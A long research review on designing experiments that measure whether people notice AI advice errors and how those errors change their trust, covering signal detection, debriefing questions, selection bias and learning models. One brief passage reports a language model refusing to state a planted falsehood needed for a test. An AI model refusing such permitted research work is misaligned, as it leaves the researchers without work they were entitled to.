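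Suppose 80% of clerks working alone hold claim 7, and 50% still hold it when the system recommends paying. The advice changed the decision of 30 out of every 80 clerks who would have held the claim, so the acceptance rate for this wrong advice is 37.5%. That is a better measure of influence than the raw 50%, but it doesn't show that the clerks who held the claim saw anything wrong with the advice. They may have hardly read it. If everyone in the control group agrees with the AI, the researchers set the acceptance rate to zero, so an error that everyone would have made alone counts as advice that nobody accepted.

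### A button for reporting errors

A button lets a participant report an error without changing her decision, and the experimenter learns when she noticed it. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment that used a "Failure" button to test whether people notice a drop in a system's reliability, rather than individual errors. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid, in 12 scenarios each. They first got used to the aid, usually over 60 trials. Over the next 100, its reliability either stayed at the original 75% or 90%, or silently dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants pressed the button when they first judged that the aid had become persistently worse.

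When the aid started at 90%, a drop of 15.7 points was needed for half of the participants to report a failure within 20 trials, but a drop of 4.6 points was enough within 100 trials. The 15.7-point figure is an extrapolation, because no drop in the experiment was larger than 10 points. When the aid started at 75%, the corresponding drops were 18.2 and 2.5 points. After 100 trials, participants therefore seem to have been better at noticing a drop from 75% than from 90%.

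A false report is a button press when the aid's reliability has not changed. The fitted model estimates that after 100 trials, the probability that a participant has made one is about 31% for an aid that started at 75% reliability and 9% for one that started at 90% (log-odds x of −0.788 and −2.359, converted with 1 / (1 + e^(−x))). The model's slopes give the probability of a report after a real drop in reliability.

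| Starting reliability | Reports after 100 trials, no drop | Reports after 100 trials, 5-point drop | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31% | 68% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 9% | 55% | 1.5 |

People using the 75% aid were more likely to press the button whether or not anything had changed. They needed a smaller drop to press it half the time because they already pressed it nearly that often when nothing had changed. When each scenario is treated as a single judgement, their sensitivity was lower. This makes sense because a five-point drop from 90% raises the number of errors in 100 trials by half, from 10 to 15, while a five-point drop from 75% raises it by only a fifth, from 25 to 30.

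These percentages are for a typical participant, but people differed greatly. The model's estimated standard deviation between people is 1.9 on the log-odds scale. With the 75% aid, someone one standard deviation more inclined to report than the typical participant has a 75% chance of making a false report, compared with 6% for someone one standard deviation less inclined. Averaged over all participants, the false-report rates are roughly 37% and 17%, higher than the typical participant's.

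False reports also accumulate over time. For the 75% aid, the typical participant's false-report rate is only 2% after 20 trials. If one group has a longer session than another, more people in that group will press the button even if its system makes no more errors.

Tan and colleagues told participants to watch for a decline, which ordinary users have no particular reason to do. *Phishing for the Truth* (Parsons, Mccormac and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of such an instruction by asking 117 people to manage 50 emails and telling only half of them that the study was about phishing. Those who were told handled the phishing emails better and took longer over their decisions. They were better at telling fake emails from real ones, not just more inclined to call an email fake.

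A button that mentions errors could have a similar effect and inflate the measured result. The experimenter could label it "query this claim" instead, so that clerks also use it for illegible receipts and missing signatures. She could also leave the button out for some participants and check whether they override faulty recommendations as often as those who have it.

### Rating every output

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts with teaching experience judged an AI system that scores educational videos. The experts first scored 12 videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its output,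 but did not tell them about the planted errors.

The researchers counted an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as catching an error. By this standard, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly doubted 10% of the correct outputs. The formulas from signal detection theory give

d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28 ≈ 1.1

c = −[z(0.44) + z(0.10)] / 2 ≈ 0.7

If the experts had also doubted 44% of the correct outputs, they would have caught just as many errors, but their sensitivity would have been zero. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that a test that counts only the errors people catch "rewards suspicion". It recommends mixing true but surprising statements in with the errors, so that people who object to anything unusual lose marks.

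The positive c means that the experts were cautious about calling an output wrong. Their caution may have been reasonable, since about three quarters of the outputs in the analysis were correct. An ideal observer with the same sensitivity, who considered missing an error and doubting a correct output equally bad, would have been even more cautious, catching 33% of the errors and wrongly doubting 6% of the correct outputs.

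The criterion also depends on the researchers' cut-off. Counting a rating of 3 as doubt would probably have produced more caught errors and more false doubts. To avoid choosing a cut-off, Dong and colleagues also calculated how often a planted error received a lower agreement rating than a correct output. This happened 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a d′ of 1.1 implies about 79%, so the two methods agree well.

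The 44% is an average over errors of different sizes. Experts caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. The researchers had dropped eight of their original 34 planted errors because the experts had no clear consensus on the right score or because recognising the error required knowledge from outside the video. These errors were probably harder to catch, so the average for all 34 might have been lower.

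Outputs assumed to be correct also need checking, because an AI system makes errors that nobody planted. Dong and colleagues excluded six unaltered outputs that differed from their reference score by more than a point. The reference can be wrong too. In one video, the narrator put the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI flagged the mistake. If the researchers had relied on the experts' consensus, they would have counted the AI's correct criticism as an error and credited any expert who rejected it with catching one.

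Planting errors can also fail because the language model refuses to state them. In the test described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the developers instructed a model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials. It refused and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed the planted error. The developers had to insert errors with code after the model had replied.

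The experts in EduPanel often doubted an output without changing their own score. They revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct, a much smaller difference than between their rates of doubt, 44% and 10%. A researcher who measured noticing by revisions would have found almost none. But an expert whose own score is right has no reason to revise it when she sees that the AI is wrong, so revisions in this design measure whether the AI changed her mind. The clerk, by contrast, has to act against the system's recommendation to stop a wrong payment.

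Participants who rate every item judge correctness far more often than they would at work, so they are likely to catch a larger share of the errors than they would in ordinary use. Asking for a rating after a random third of the items, including correct ones, would prompt participants less often without revealing which items are faulty.

A study of rare errors also has too few errors to measure one person's sensitivity well. If the clerk catches both errors in her 20 claims and flags nothing else, her hit rate is 100% and her false alarm rate is zero, which makes d′ infinite. The usual remedy is to add one half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, then add one half to the number of false alarms and one to the number of correct recommendations. This gives her a d′ of 2.9. But a clerk who flags nothing at all gets a corrected hit rate of 0.5/3 and a corrected false alarm rate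 of 0.5/19, so her d′ is about 1.0 although she has shown no ability to find errors. Researchers should therefore combine many people's answers before calculating sensitivity.

### Records of what people looked at

A log records whether the clerk opened the receipt for claim 7, but not whether she took in its contents. In the spacecraft experiments by Manzey and colleagues, more than half of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to check it.

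Looking time is more informative, provided the experimenter compares it with the same person's looking time on correct recommendations. If a clerk usually looks at a receipt for three seconds but looks at one for nine, she has probably seen something that does not fit. But she may instead have found the handwriting hard to read, so the experimenter should include messy receipts with some of the correct claims.

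Logging can change how people check, although it doesn't make them suspicious. To record clicks, the experimenter has to hide information that might otherwise be in plain view, and people may check less when each check takes a click. Asking people what they saw right after a decision helps to interpret the log, but it also reveals what the study is about. Manzey and colleagues asked only once, at the end. To keep students from predicting which diagnosis would be the last, they told every group to expect five half-hour blocks, although some students worked for only one.

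### Questions at the end

An open question such as "did you notice anything unusual?" doesn't disturb the task, but the answers are easy to misread. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed people in the United Kingdom five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. For one group, the fourth video was a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. Afterwards, 32.9% of this group said they had noticed something out of the ordinary, but so did 34.1% of people who had seen only genuine videos. Without this control group, a third of the people shown the deepfake would seem to have spotted it.

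Anyone who answered yes also had to name the video and explain what was odd about it. A study of AI advice should ask for the same detail and count a report only if it identifies the faulty recommendation. A more direct question might not have solved the problem. Lewis and colleagues warned a third group in advance that at least one video was fake, but only 21.6% of that group selected the deepfake alone, and nearly half chose more than one video.

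People can also fail to report things they did notice. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, an unexpected red line appeared on one side for a fifth of a second. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. The researchers then told participants about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of those who had said no, 63.6% answered correctly, while guessing would give 50%. If the rest of the group guessed, about a quarter of the people who denied noticing anything had registered which side the line was on.

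In a later experiment, Nartker and colleagues asked the same question of people who had been shown no extra object. Of these people, 7.2% said yes, compared with 71% of those who had been shown one. These rates give a criterion of 0.45, so people were again cautious about saying yes. They may have doubted that what they saw counted as unusual, or worried that a yes would suggest they had neglected the main task. A clerk who has already paid claim 7 has a further reason to deny noticing the error.

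An experimenter can adapt the second question to AI advice by showing participants two recommendations from the session, one of them faulty, and asking which was wrong. Because they have to choose one, participants who are cautious about reporting errors can't just answer no. But they may work out the answer on the spot instead of remembering the error, so the question should not display the evidence again, and a comparison group that never saw the two recommendations during the task should also answer it. The question has to come last, after the trust rating, because participants learn from it that the system made an error.

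### When trust does not fall

If a study finds no significant difference in trust between people whose system made errors and people whose system made none, forgiveness is only one of many possible explanations.

| Possible reason | What would separate it from the others |
|---|---|
| They met no error | The log of recommendations shown |
| They did not look | The log of what they opened |
| They looked but did not recognise the error | Reports that name the faulty item |
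| They noticed but blamed themselves or the task | A question about what caused the problem |
| They noticed but had expected about that many errors | Their estimate of the error rate, before and after |
| Their trust fell and then recovered | Ratings at several points after the error |
| They lost trust only in one kind of recommendation | Separate ratings for each kind |
| The control group thought it saw errors too | False reports in the control group |
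| Their trust was already too low to fall much | A rating at the start |
| The study was too small | The confidence interval for the difference |

The confidence interval is the best place to start, because there may be nothing to explain. With 50 people per group and an observed fall in trust of 0.1 standard deviations, the 95% interval runs from a rise of about 0.3 to a fall of about 0.5. If only 40% of people noticed an error, and missed errors have no effect, a fall of 0.5 in the group average would mean a fall of about 1.2 among those who noticed. The study would therefore be compatible both with no effect and with a very large loss of trust among people who noticed an error.

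If the interval is narrow enough to rule out a fall in trust that would matter, the next step is to check what share of people noticed the error. A study in which 5% of people named the faulty item gives almost no evidence about how they respond to errors they notice, though it is good evidence that errors this hard to see will not reduce trust in ordinary use. If 80% named it, the explanations further down the table become more likely, and several of them call for opposite responses. For example, a clerk who expected two errors in 20 claims may already have the right amount of trust, while one who blames herself for the system's mistake will go on trusting it too much.

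Some of these measures interfere with each other. Asking what caused a problem reveals that there was one, and asking for trust ratings repeatedly can make participants wonder why. The experimenter should use the least revealing measures first, and can give the others to only a random subset of participants.

### Comparing only the people who noticed

When few participants notice the errors, comparing only those who did with the whole control group can make it look as if the errors reduced trust when they did not.

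Suppose that half of all clerks are careful and would rate the system 4 out of 7, that the other half are easy-going and would rate it 5, and that errors don't affect anyone's rating. If 80% of the careful clerks and 20% of the easy-going ones notice an error, the clerks who noticed will give an average rating of 4.2, and those who missed it will average 4.8. The control group, which contains equal numbers of both types, will average 4.5. It will look as if noticing an error lowers trust and missing one raises it.

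Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain that randomly assigned groups stop being comparable once the researcher selects people by something the treatment could have affected. The resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction. For example, clerks who know the expense rules well might notice more errors and also appreciate how much tedious work the system saves them, so selecting the clerks who noticed errors would hide a real fall in trust. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals had selected participants by, or adjusted for, something measured after the treatment.

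Selecting people in both groups can still bias the comparison. For example, people who noticed a real error are likely to be different kinds of people from those in the control group who falsely reported one. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) shows that the bias can remain even when equal shares of each group pass the check, because different people may pass in each.

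They also derive limits on how far off the answer could be. Similar reasoning shows that comparing noticers with the whole control group can establish little. If 40% of people noticed the error, they should be compared with the 40% of the control group who would have noticed one, but nobody knows who those people are. In the worst case, they are the 40% with the lowest trust. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, those people average almost one standard deviation below the control group's mean. Noticers could then differ from the control group by 0.7 standard deviations even if noticing had no effect.

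Park and colleagues' study of moral judgements provides some evidence that selection alone does not explain why people who flagged the planted error trusted the system less. If it did, those who missed the error should have trusted the system more than people who read sound reasoning, and they did not. Selection may still have exaggerated the difference.

The safest analysis compares everyone assigned to see errors with everyone in the control group, whether or not they noticed an error. Anthis and colleagues planned their study of AI-drawn diagrams this way, preregistering a comparison of the average bids of people assigned to see different numbers of errors. The earlier method of dividing the difference by the share who noticed assumes that missed errors don't change trust, but a clerk who never notices an error might still trust the system less after a morning when the totals didn't add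 up. Aronow and colleagues urge caution with this kind of calculation because the data can't confirm that assumption.

Randomising visibility weakens the assumption. The experimenter gives everyone the same faulty recommendations but shows half of them the receipt next to the recommendation, while the other half have to click to see it. Because an open receipt might affect trust by itself, she also needs two control groups with no errors, one for each display. Suppose that 80% notice the error when the receipt is open and 30% when it is hidden, and that trust falls by 0.40 and 0.15 standard deviations compared with the matching control groups. The effect of noticing is then

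(0.40 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.5 standard deviations

Any effect that errors have without being noticed cancels out if it is the same under both displays. This design needs a large sample, about 500 people in each of the four groups for 80% power.

Alternatively, after participants decide on claim 7, the experimenter can send a random half of them a message saying that the recommendation was wrong. How careful people are doesn't affect who gets the message, and nearly everyone who gets it knows about the error. But learning of an error from a message differs somewhat from finding it. The clerk also learns that she missed it, and she may wonder why someone else was checking. Messages confirming some of the correct recommendations would make this one less conspicuous.

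To test whether careful people react differently to errors, the experimenter can measure carefulness before anyone sees an error and then compare careful people in both groups. But a test of error-finding may make participants more watchful, while measuring carefulness afterwards can bias the comparison. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off. Giving the test some days earlier, as part of what looks like a different study, should reduce its effect on participants without biasing the comparison.

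## What a noticed error does to trust

Few experiments on trust measure whether people notice errors. Most tell every participant about the errors, either by showing the right answer after each recommendation or by summarising the system's record, so their results describe people who know the system was wrong.

### The number of errors

In a study of AI-drawn diagrams by Anthis and colleagues, participants saw one, three or five errors in ten diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, for which they had to write the instructions themselves. Each correct diagram earned them 50 cents. The price of each attempt was random, and participants bought the attempt only if their bid was at least as high as the price, so their best strategy was to bid exactly what they thought it was worth.

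| Errors in ten diagrams | Average bid | Bid that would match the tool's record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column multiplies the share of correct diagrams by 50 cents. More errors led to lower bids, but between one error and five, the average bid fell by only 22% while the tool's success rate fell by 44%. Participants may have doubted that their own instructions would work as well as the ones they had seen, but that doubt alone would have lowered all the bids by about the same proportion.

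They may instead have combined the ten diagrams with what they already believed about AI tools, which would be sensible because ten attempts are a small sample. A tool that succeeds 70% of the time has a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right.

The experiment had no group that saw a perfect tool, so it shows what extra errors cost but not what the first one costs.

People who had seen the tool fail on the simplest diagrams bid 23 cents on average, not significantly less than the 25 cents bid by those who had seen it fail on the most complex ones. This may not conflict with the experiments by Madhavan and colleagues, in which an aid that failed on easy trials lost more trust, because the two studies measured different things. When Anthis and colleagues asked people before and after the task how useful they expected AI to be, errors on easy diagrams reduced the ratings slightly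 more than errors on complex ones. As in the research that Patton and Wickens reviewed, attitudes may have changed more than behaviour.

In an exploratory analysis, the effect was larger among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. After five errors, they bid significantly less if the errors were on easy diagrams. People who follow AI more closely may already expect it to fail at simple things.

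### Timing and severity

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied when a single error came and how severe it was. They asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for threats or social media moderators protecting children. Each person saw 14 images that an AI system had classified. In most groups the system made one error, a false alarm, on the first image, the last image or a random one. In the others it made none. A separate sample of 117 people had judged which false alarms were severe.

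At the end, participants rated their agreement with 12 statements about the system, which gave a trust score from 1 to 5.

| Type of error | On the first image | At a random position | On the last image | No error shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Minor errors had no visible effect on trust, regardless of when they occurred. Participants saw the correct classification after every image, so nearly all of them must have known about the error. People can evidently know that a system has made a mistake without trusting it less.

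Severe errors lowered trust, and trust was lowest when the severe error came last. The evidence that timing mattered is weaker than the table suggests. Both groups in the last column saw a perfect system, yet their average scores differ by 0.14, which gives an idea of how much the averages vary by chance. Trust was 0.26 lower when the severe error was on the last image than when it was on the first, with a rough 95% confidence interval from zero to 0.5. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no errors, the evidence that timing and severity interact weakened from p = 0.005 to p = 0.08.

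Each of the 16 groups had about 23 people, so comparisons within one setting are even less certain. In the military setting, people who saw a severe error on the last image trusted the system 0.85 points less than the matching group that saw no error. In the social media setting, the difference was 0.55 points, which was not significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. However, the pattern did not differ detectably between the settings in a direct test (p = 0.58), so these results don't show that late, severe errors matter only in military work. Freel and colleagues also don't list the difference between a severe error on the last image and one on the first among their significant comparisons.

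Three of the 12 statements were about risk, including one that it is risky to interact with the system. A severe error is a reason to agree with that statement even if the system hardly ever makes one. One participant said, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Some of the fall in measured trust may therefore reflect a belief that errors in this job are dangerous rather than that the system is unreliable.

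Participants said whether they agreed with each classification before they saw the right answer, according to the survey in the paper's appendix. These responses could have shown who noticed the error unaided, but Freel and colleagues do not report them. Their averages combine people who noticed the error themselves with people who learned of it only when they saw the right answer.

### When people give their ratings

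Freel and colleagues measured trust once, after the last image, so people who saw an error on the first image then saw 13 correct classifications that could restore their trust. A late error can therefore seem to reduce trust more than an early one, even if each reduces it by the same amount when it happens.

Suppose an error lowers the clerk's trust by one point, and each correct recommendation afterwards restores a tenth of a point until her trust returns to its original level. She rates the system after each of her 20 claims.

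| Measure | Error on claim 3 | Error on claim 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall straight after the error | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trust still missing after claim 20 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average loss over all 20 ratings | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The early and late errors were equally harmful, but only the drop in trust immediately after each error shows this. If trust is measured only at the end of the session, the late error looks worse. Averaging the ratings makes the early error look twice as bad, because the session ends before most of the late error's effect on trust can be included.

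*How Can I Trust You?*, the December 2025 study of automated cars, describes such a conflict in earlier research. One study measured trust with a questionnaire at the end and found that late failures did more damage, while another added up changes in trust during the session and found that early failures did.

To avoid both problems, the researchers had 40 people in a driving simulator rate their trust in the car aloud, from 1 to 7, eight times per drive. On the third drive, which lasted about 15 minutes, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Both swerves came early for half the drivers and late for the other half. Drivers gave one rating 10 seconds after each swerve and another 90 seconds after it.

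Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, compared with each driver's rating just before the failure. The difference was not significant. The rough 95% confidence interval runs from a fall 12 percentage points larger after early failures to one 19 points larger after late failures, so the study rules out only a large effect of timing. Drivers who experienced early failures regained their trust by the end of the drive, so a rating taken only then would have missed the drop.

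A drawback of frequent ratings is that people may rate the latest event instead of the system. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), people rated their trust after each of 20 videos of an automated car. Their ratings of a video in which the automation failed differed sharply from their ratings of the videos just before and after it. If trust in the system had fallen, some of the loss should have carried over to the next video. An experimenter can reduce this problem by asking the clerk how well they expect the system to do on the next 20 claims.

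### Trust after each recommendation

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured people's trust in an automated aid after each of its 40 recommendations. The 75 participants first looked at 150 pictures. They then saw pairs of pictures and chose the one they had seen before. After each choice, the aid recommended one of the two pictures, and participants could change their answer. They then learned whether their final answer was correct, and therefore whether the aid had been right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

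| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

An error lowered trust about three times as much as a correct recommendation raised it. At an error rate of 10%, a person gets nine correct recommendations for each error, so her trust can keep rising. At the end of the experiment, trust averaged 82 among people whose aid was right 90% of the time and 57 among those whose aid was right 70% of the time. In the spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain the trust they lost after one failure. The errors in the picture task were frequent and had little consequence for the participants, which may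 be why people regained trust sooner.

Wrong advice reduced trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong. People who started with the right answer lost 5.0 points of trust if they switched to a wrong answer on the aid's advice and 3.7 if they kept their answer, even though the aid made the same mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome.

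Another explanation is possible because participants chose whether to follow the aid. They probably switched most often when they trusted it, so their trust had further to fall. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by randomizing whether an accepted error does harm. For example, some of the clerk's wrong payments would go through, while the bank would return others because of an unrelated problem with the account.

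If outcome bias explains the result, the clerk will lose less trust over claim 7 if she catches the error before paying than if an auditor finds it the following spring. A tool that helps her catch errors in time would then lead her to notice more errors but lose less trust over each one.

People also seemed to compare the aid with themselves. When they ended up with the wrong answer after wrong advice, their trust fell 5.0 points if their first answer had been right and 4.2 if it had been wrong, though this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). The evidence is stronger for correct advice, which raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a person's mistake and 1.2 when it confirmed her answer. A system may therefore gain less trust when its users already know the answer, and lose slightly more if it gets that answer wrong.

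### The first-failure effect

The first-failure effect is the claim that the first error a person notices lowers trust more than later ones do. If this is true, a system loses much of the trust it will ever lose once a person notices a single error, and making the system slightly more reliable will hardly help unless it prevents that error.

The usual explanation is that people expect automation to be perfect, so they learn otherwise from the first error and later errors only confirm it. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues describe the evidence that people expect perfection as contradictory. Researchers can also remove the expectation by accident. Yang and colleagues told participants that the aid was imperfect, and Freel and colleagues told theirs that the system "may not be perfect", so neither study was likely to produce a strong first-failure effect of this kind.

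A first error could matter more than a later one even to someone with no such expectation who simply keeps a tally. If the clerk notices an error after ten correct recommendations, the error rate she has seen rises from zero to 9%. If she notices another after ten more correct recommendations, it rises from 5% to 9%. The first error changes her estimate by about twice as much as the second because she had seen fewer recommendations by then.

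The rough trust ratings in the spacecraft experiment fit the claim, since students lost less trust after a second failure than after their first. Some evidence also suggests that a bad start can do lasting damage to trust. *Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse*, a research blog post from Dalhousie University in Canada, describes an experiment in which automation improved from 50% to 100% reliability over 300 trials. Trust fell throughout, even after the errors stopped. But participants encountered dozens of errors, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the first.

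Other results don't support the claim. In the study by Yang and colleagues, people using the 70% aid met 12 errors and people using the 90% aid met four. If later errors reduced trust less, the average error should have reduced it less with the 70% aid, but reliability had no significant effect on the size of the changes. With 25 people per group, though, the researchers could easily have missed a difference of two points, about half the average loss. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, bids fell about as much between three and five errors as between one and three. No group saw zero errors, so the study can't show whether the first error lowered bids more than either step did.

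Researchers often cite studies of early and late errors in this debate, but those studies test when in a task an error does the most harm, which is a different question. Freel and colleagues cite one robot study in which failures at the end of a task did the most harm and another in which severe errors at the start did. When a person sees only one error, however, it is their first regardless of when it occurs. The driving study had two failures in each drive, but it compared early pairs with late pairs. Its drivers had also already experienced a drive in which the car swerved slightly, so even the early failures were not their first sign of trouble.

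An experimenter could test the idea directly by giving every clerk a faulty recommendation on claim 16 and a random half of them another on claim 6, then comparing how far trust falls after claim 16 in the two groups. The measured error comes at the same position for everyone, but the groups still differ in other ways. Clerks seeing their first error at claim 16 have just had 15 correct recommendations in a row, while the others have had only nine. No design can equalise both the position of the error and the number of correct recommendations in a row before it, because an earlier error always breaks the run.

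Clerks who have already encountered an error will probably also start from lower trust, so the result can depend on whether the drop is measured in points or percentages. Suppose that trust falls from 6 to 4.5 among clerks encountering their first error and from 4 to 3 among those encountering their second. The first error lowers trust by more points (1.5 compared with 1), but both lower it by 25%. The driving study used percentages for this reason. An experimenter should choose between the two measures before seeing the data.

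Missed errors can hide a first-failure effect. Pilots in the pooled flight simulator studies noticed more events after an earlier failure. If clerks showed the same increase and each noticed error reduced trust by the same amount, the average fall in trust across all clerks would be a third larger after the later error than after the first. The first error could therefore reduce trust more among people who notice it and still appear less damaging in the group averages.

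### Algorithm aversion

The best-known claim about errors and trust is that people forgive other people's mistakes more readily than a machine's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested this in five forecasting experiments in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first, 361 people and a statistical model used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done compared with their classmates. Some participants first saw how accurate the model was on 15 students, some saw how accurate they were themselves, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's later forecasts or their own would determine their bonus.

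The model forecast more accurately than people in all five experiments, but participants who had seen its results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People's confidence in their own forecasts did not fall significantly after they saw their own, larger errors. Of the participants who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better, yet this group was less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. The pattern also held when participants chose between the model and another person's forecasts instead of their own.

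The word "err" in the paper's subtitle can mislead a reader interested in rare errors, because the model in these experiments was visibly imprecise nearly every time. Its predictions were off by an average of about 23 percentile points, compared with 27 for the participants' own, and judging by its bonuses, it came within five points of the truth only 18% of the time. Before they saw this, people knew only that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated model, so it was reasonable to lose some confidence in it, but a mistake to prefer an even less accurate forecaster. People may react differently to a system that is right nine times out of ten.

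*Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a later series of similar experiments, found that the aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller. Participants in the 2015 experiments had to use either the model's forecasts or the human ones for every round. But in a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts, even slightly.

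In another common design, people make an estimate, see advice and then revise the estimate as much as they like. According to *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, a conference abstract, such studies rarely find algorithm aversion. Most find either no difference or algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to the same advice if they think it comes from an algorithm.

Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, used this design to study what happens after one severe error. The 87 participants forecast a river's water level over ten rounds. They all received the same advice, presented as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert. The advice was badly wrong in the first round, when anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money, but good in the other nine.

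In the rounds after the error, people's use of the algorithm's advice grew faster than their use of the expert's, so the error did not turn them against the algorithm more than against the expert. Across all rounds, they moved 40% of the way from their own forecast towards the algorithm's advice and 31% of the way towards the expert's. But everyone saw the error, so the experiment can't show how much it reduced the use of either adviser. The error also came in the first round, before a run of good advice could raise people's expectations.

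People's beliefs about whether a system can improve may explain some of the variation. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike humans, can't learn from their mistakes. Telling people that an algorithm can learn made them more willing to use it. If a particular system can't learn, people have good reason to expect more errors after seeing one. The expense system will misread the same hotel's receipts until somebody fixes it, while a colleague might make the mistake only once.

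People's general dislike of AI now looks modest. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results from 76,142 people, found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations, though this depended strongly on the context and on how researchers studied it. The average covers consumers' responses to AI in general, not just to AI that has made a mistake.

The comparison with human advisers is often irrelevant to a study of rare errors. The clerk has no human adviser to switch to, and her employer wants to know how much she trusts the system after an error compared with how much she would have trusted it had it been right. Most of the evidence so far comes from systems that give a number, a label or a diagnosis. A chatbot can also explain its answers and respond to objections. Jones and colleagues suggest this could either help people judge its competence or persuade them to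 overlook its mistakes.

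## How trust follows the error rate over many recommendations

The experiments on single errors last minutes or hours, but the clerk may use the expense system for years. Her employer would like her trust to settle at a justified level and to change if the system gets better or worse. Whether that happens depends on how she combines each new recommendation with the ones before it. Most models of this process describe a person's estimate of the system's reliability, not their trust, which also depends on factors such as how much harm an error does.

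### Two models of learning

Suppose for now that the clerk always learns whether a recommendation was right. She could keep a tally:

estimate = (a + correct) / (a + b + correct + wrong)

The numbers *a* and *b* represent her starting belief, as if she had already seen *a* correct and *b* wrong recommendations. This count model follows from Bayes' rule if she is certain that the system's reliability never changes. If her estimate is 90% after 10 observations, counting those in *a* and *b*, an error lowers it to 9/11, or 82%. If it is 90% after 50 observations, the same error lowers it only to 45/51, or 88%. Every observation has the same weight, so an error lowers her estimate less as observations accumulate.

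The delta rule instead moves her estimate a fixed share of the way towards the latest outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, an error lowers an estimate of 90% to 0.9 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 81%. The size of this drop doesn't depend on how many recommendations she has already seen.

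| Model | Estimate after an error, starting from 90% | Correct recommendations needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Count, 10 observations | 82% | 9 |
| Count, 50 observations | 88% | 9 |
| Delta rule, α = 0.03 | 87% | about 8 |
| Delta rule, α = 0.1 | 81% | about 6 |
| Delta rule, α = 0.35 | 59% | about 3 |

A high learning rate produces a large drop and a quick recovery, because new outcomes soon replace old ones. At a rate of 0.1, the last ten recommendations account for 65% of the clerk's estimate.

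The choice of model matters most when errors are rare. Suppose the system makes exactly one error in every 100 recommendations. A long tally would give a reliability of 99%. With the delta rule and a learning rate of 0.1, the clerk's estimate would fall to about 90% after each error, rise above 99% after 22 correct recommendations, and stay there until the next error. She would underestimate the system's reliability for 22 of every 100 recommendations and overestimate it for the other 78. A researcher who asked her at a random moment would usually conclude that she neglected rare errors, as many people seemed to do in the gambling experiments.

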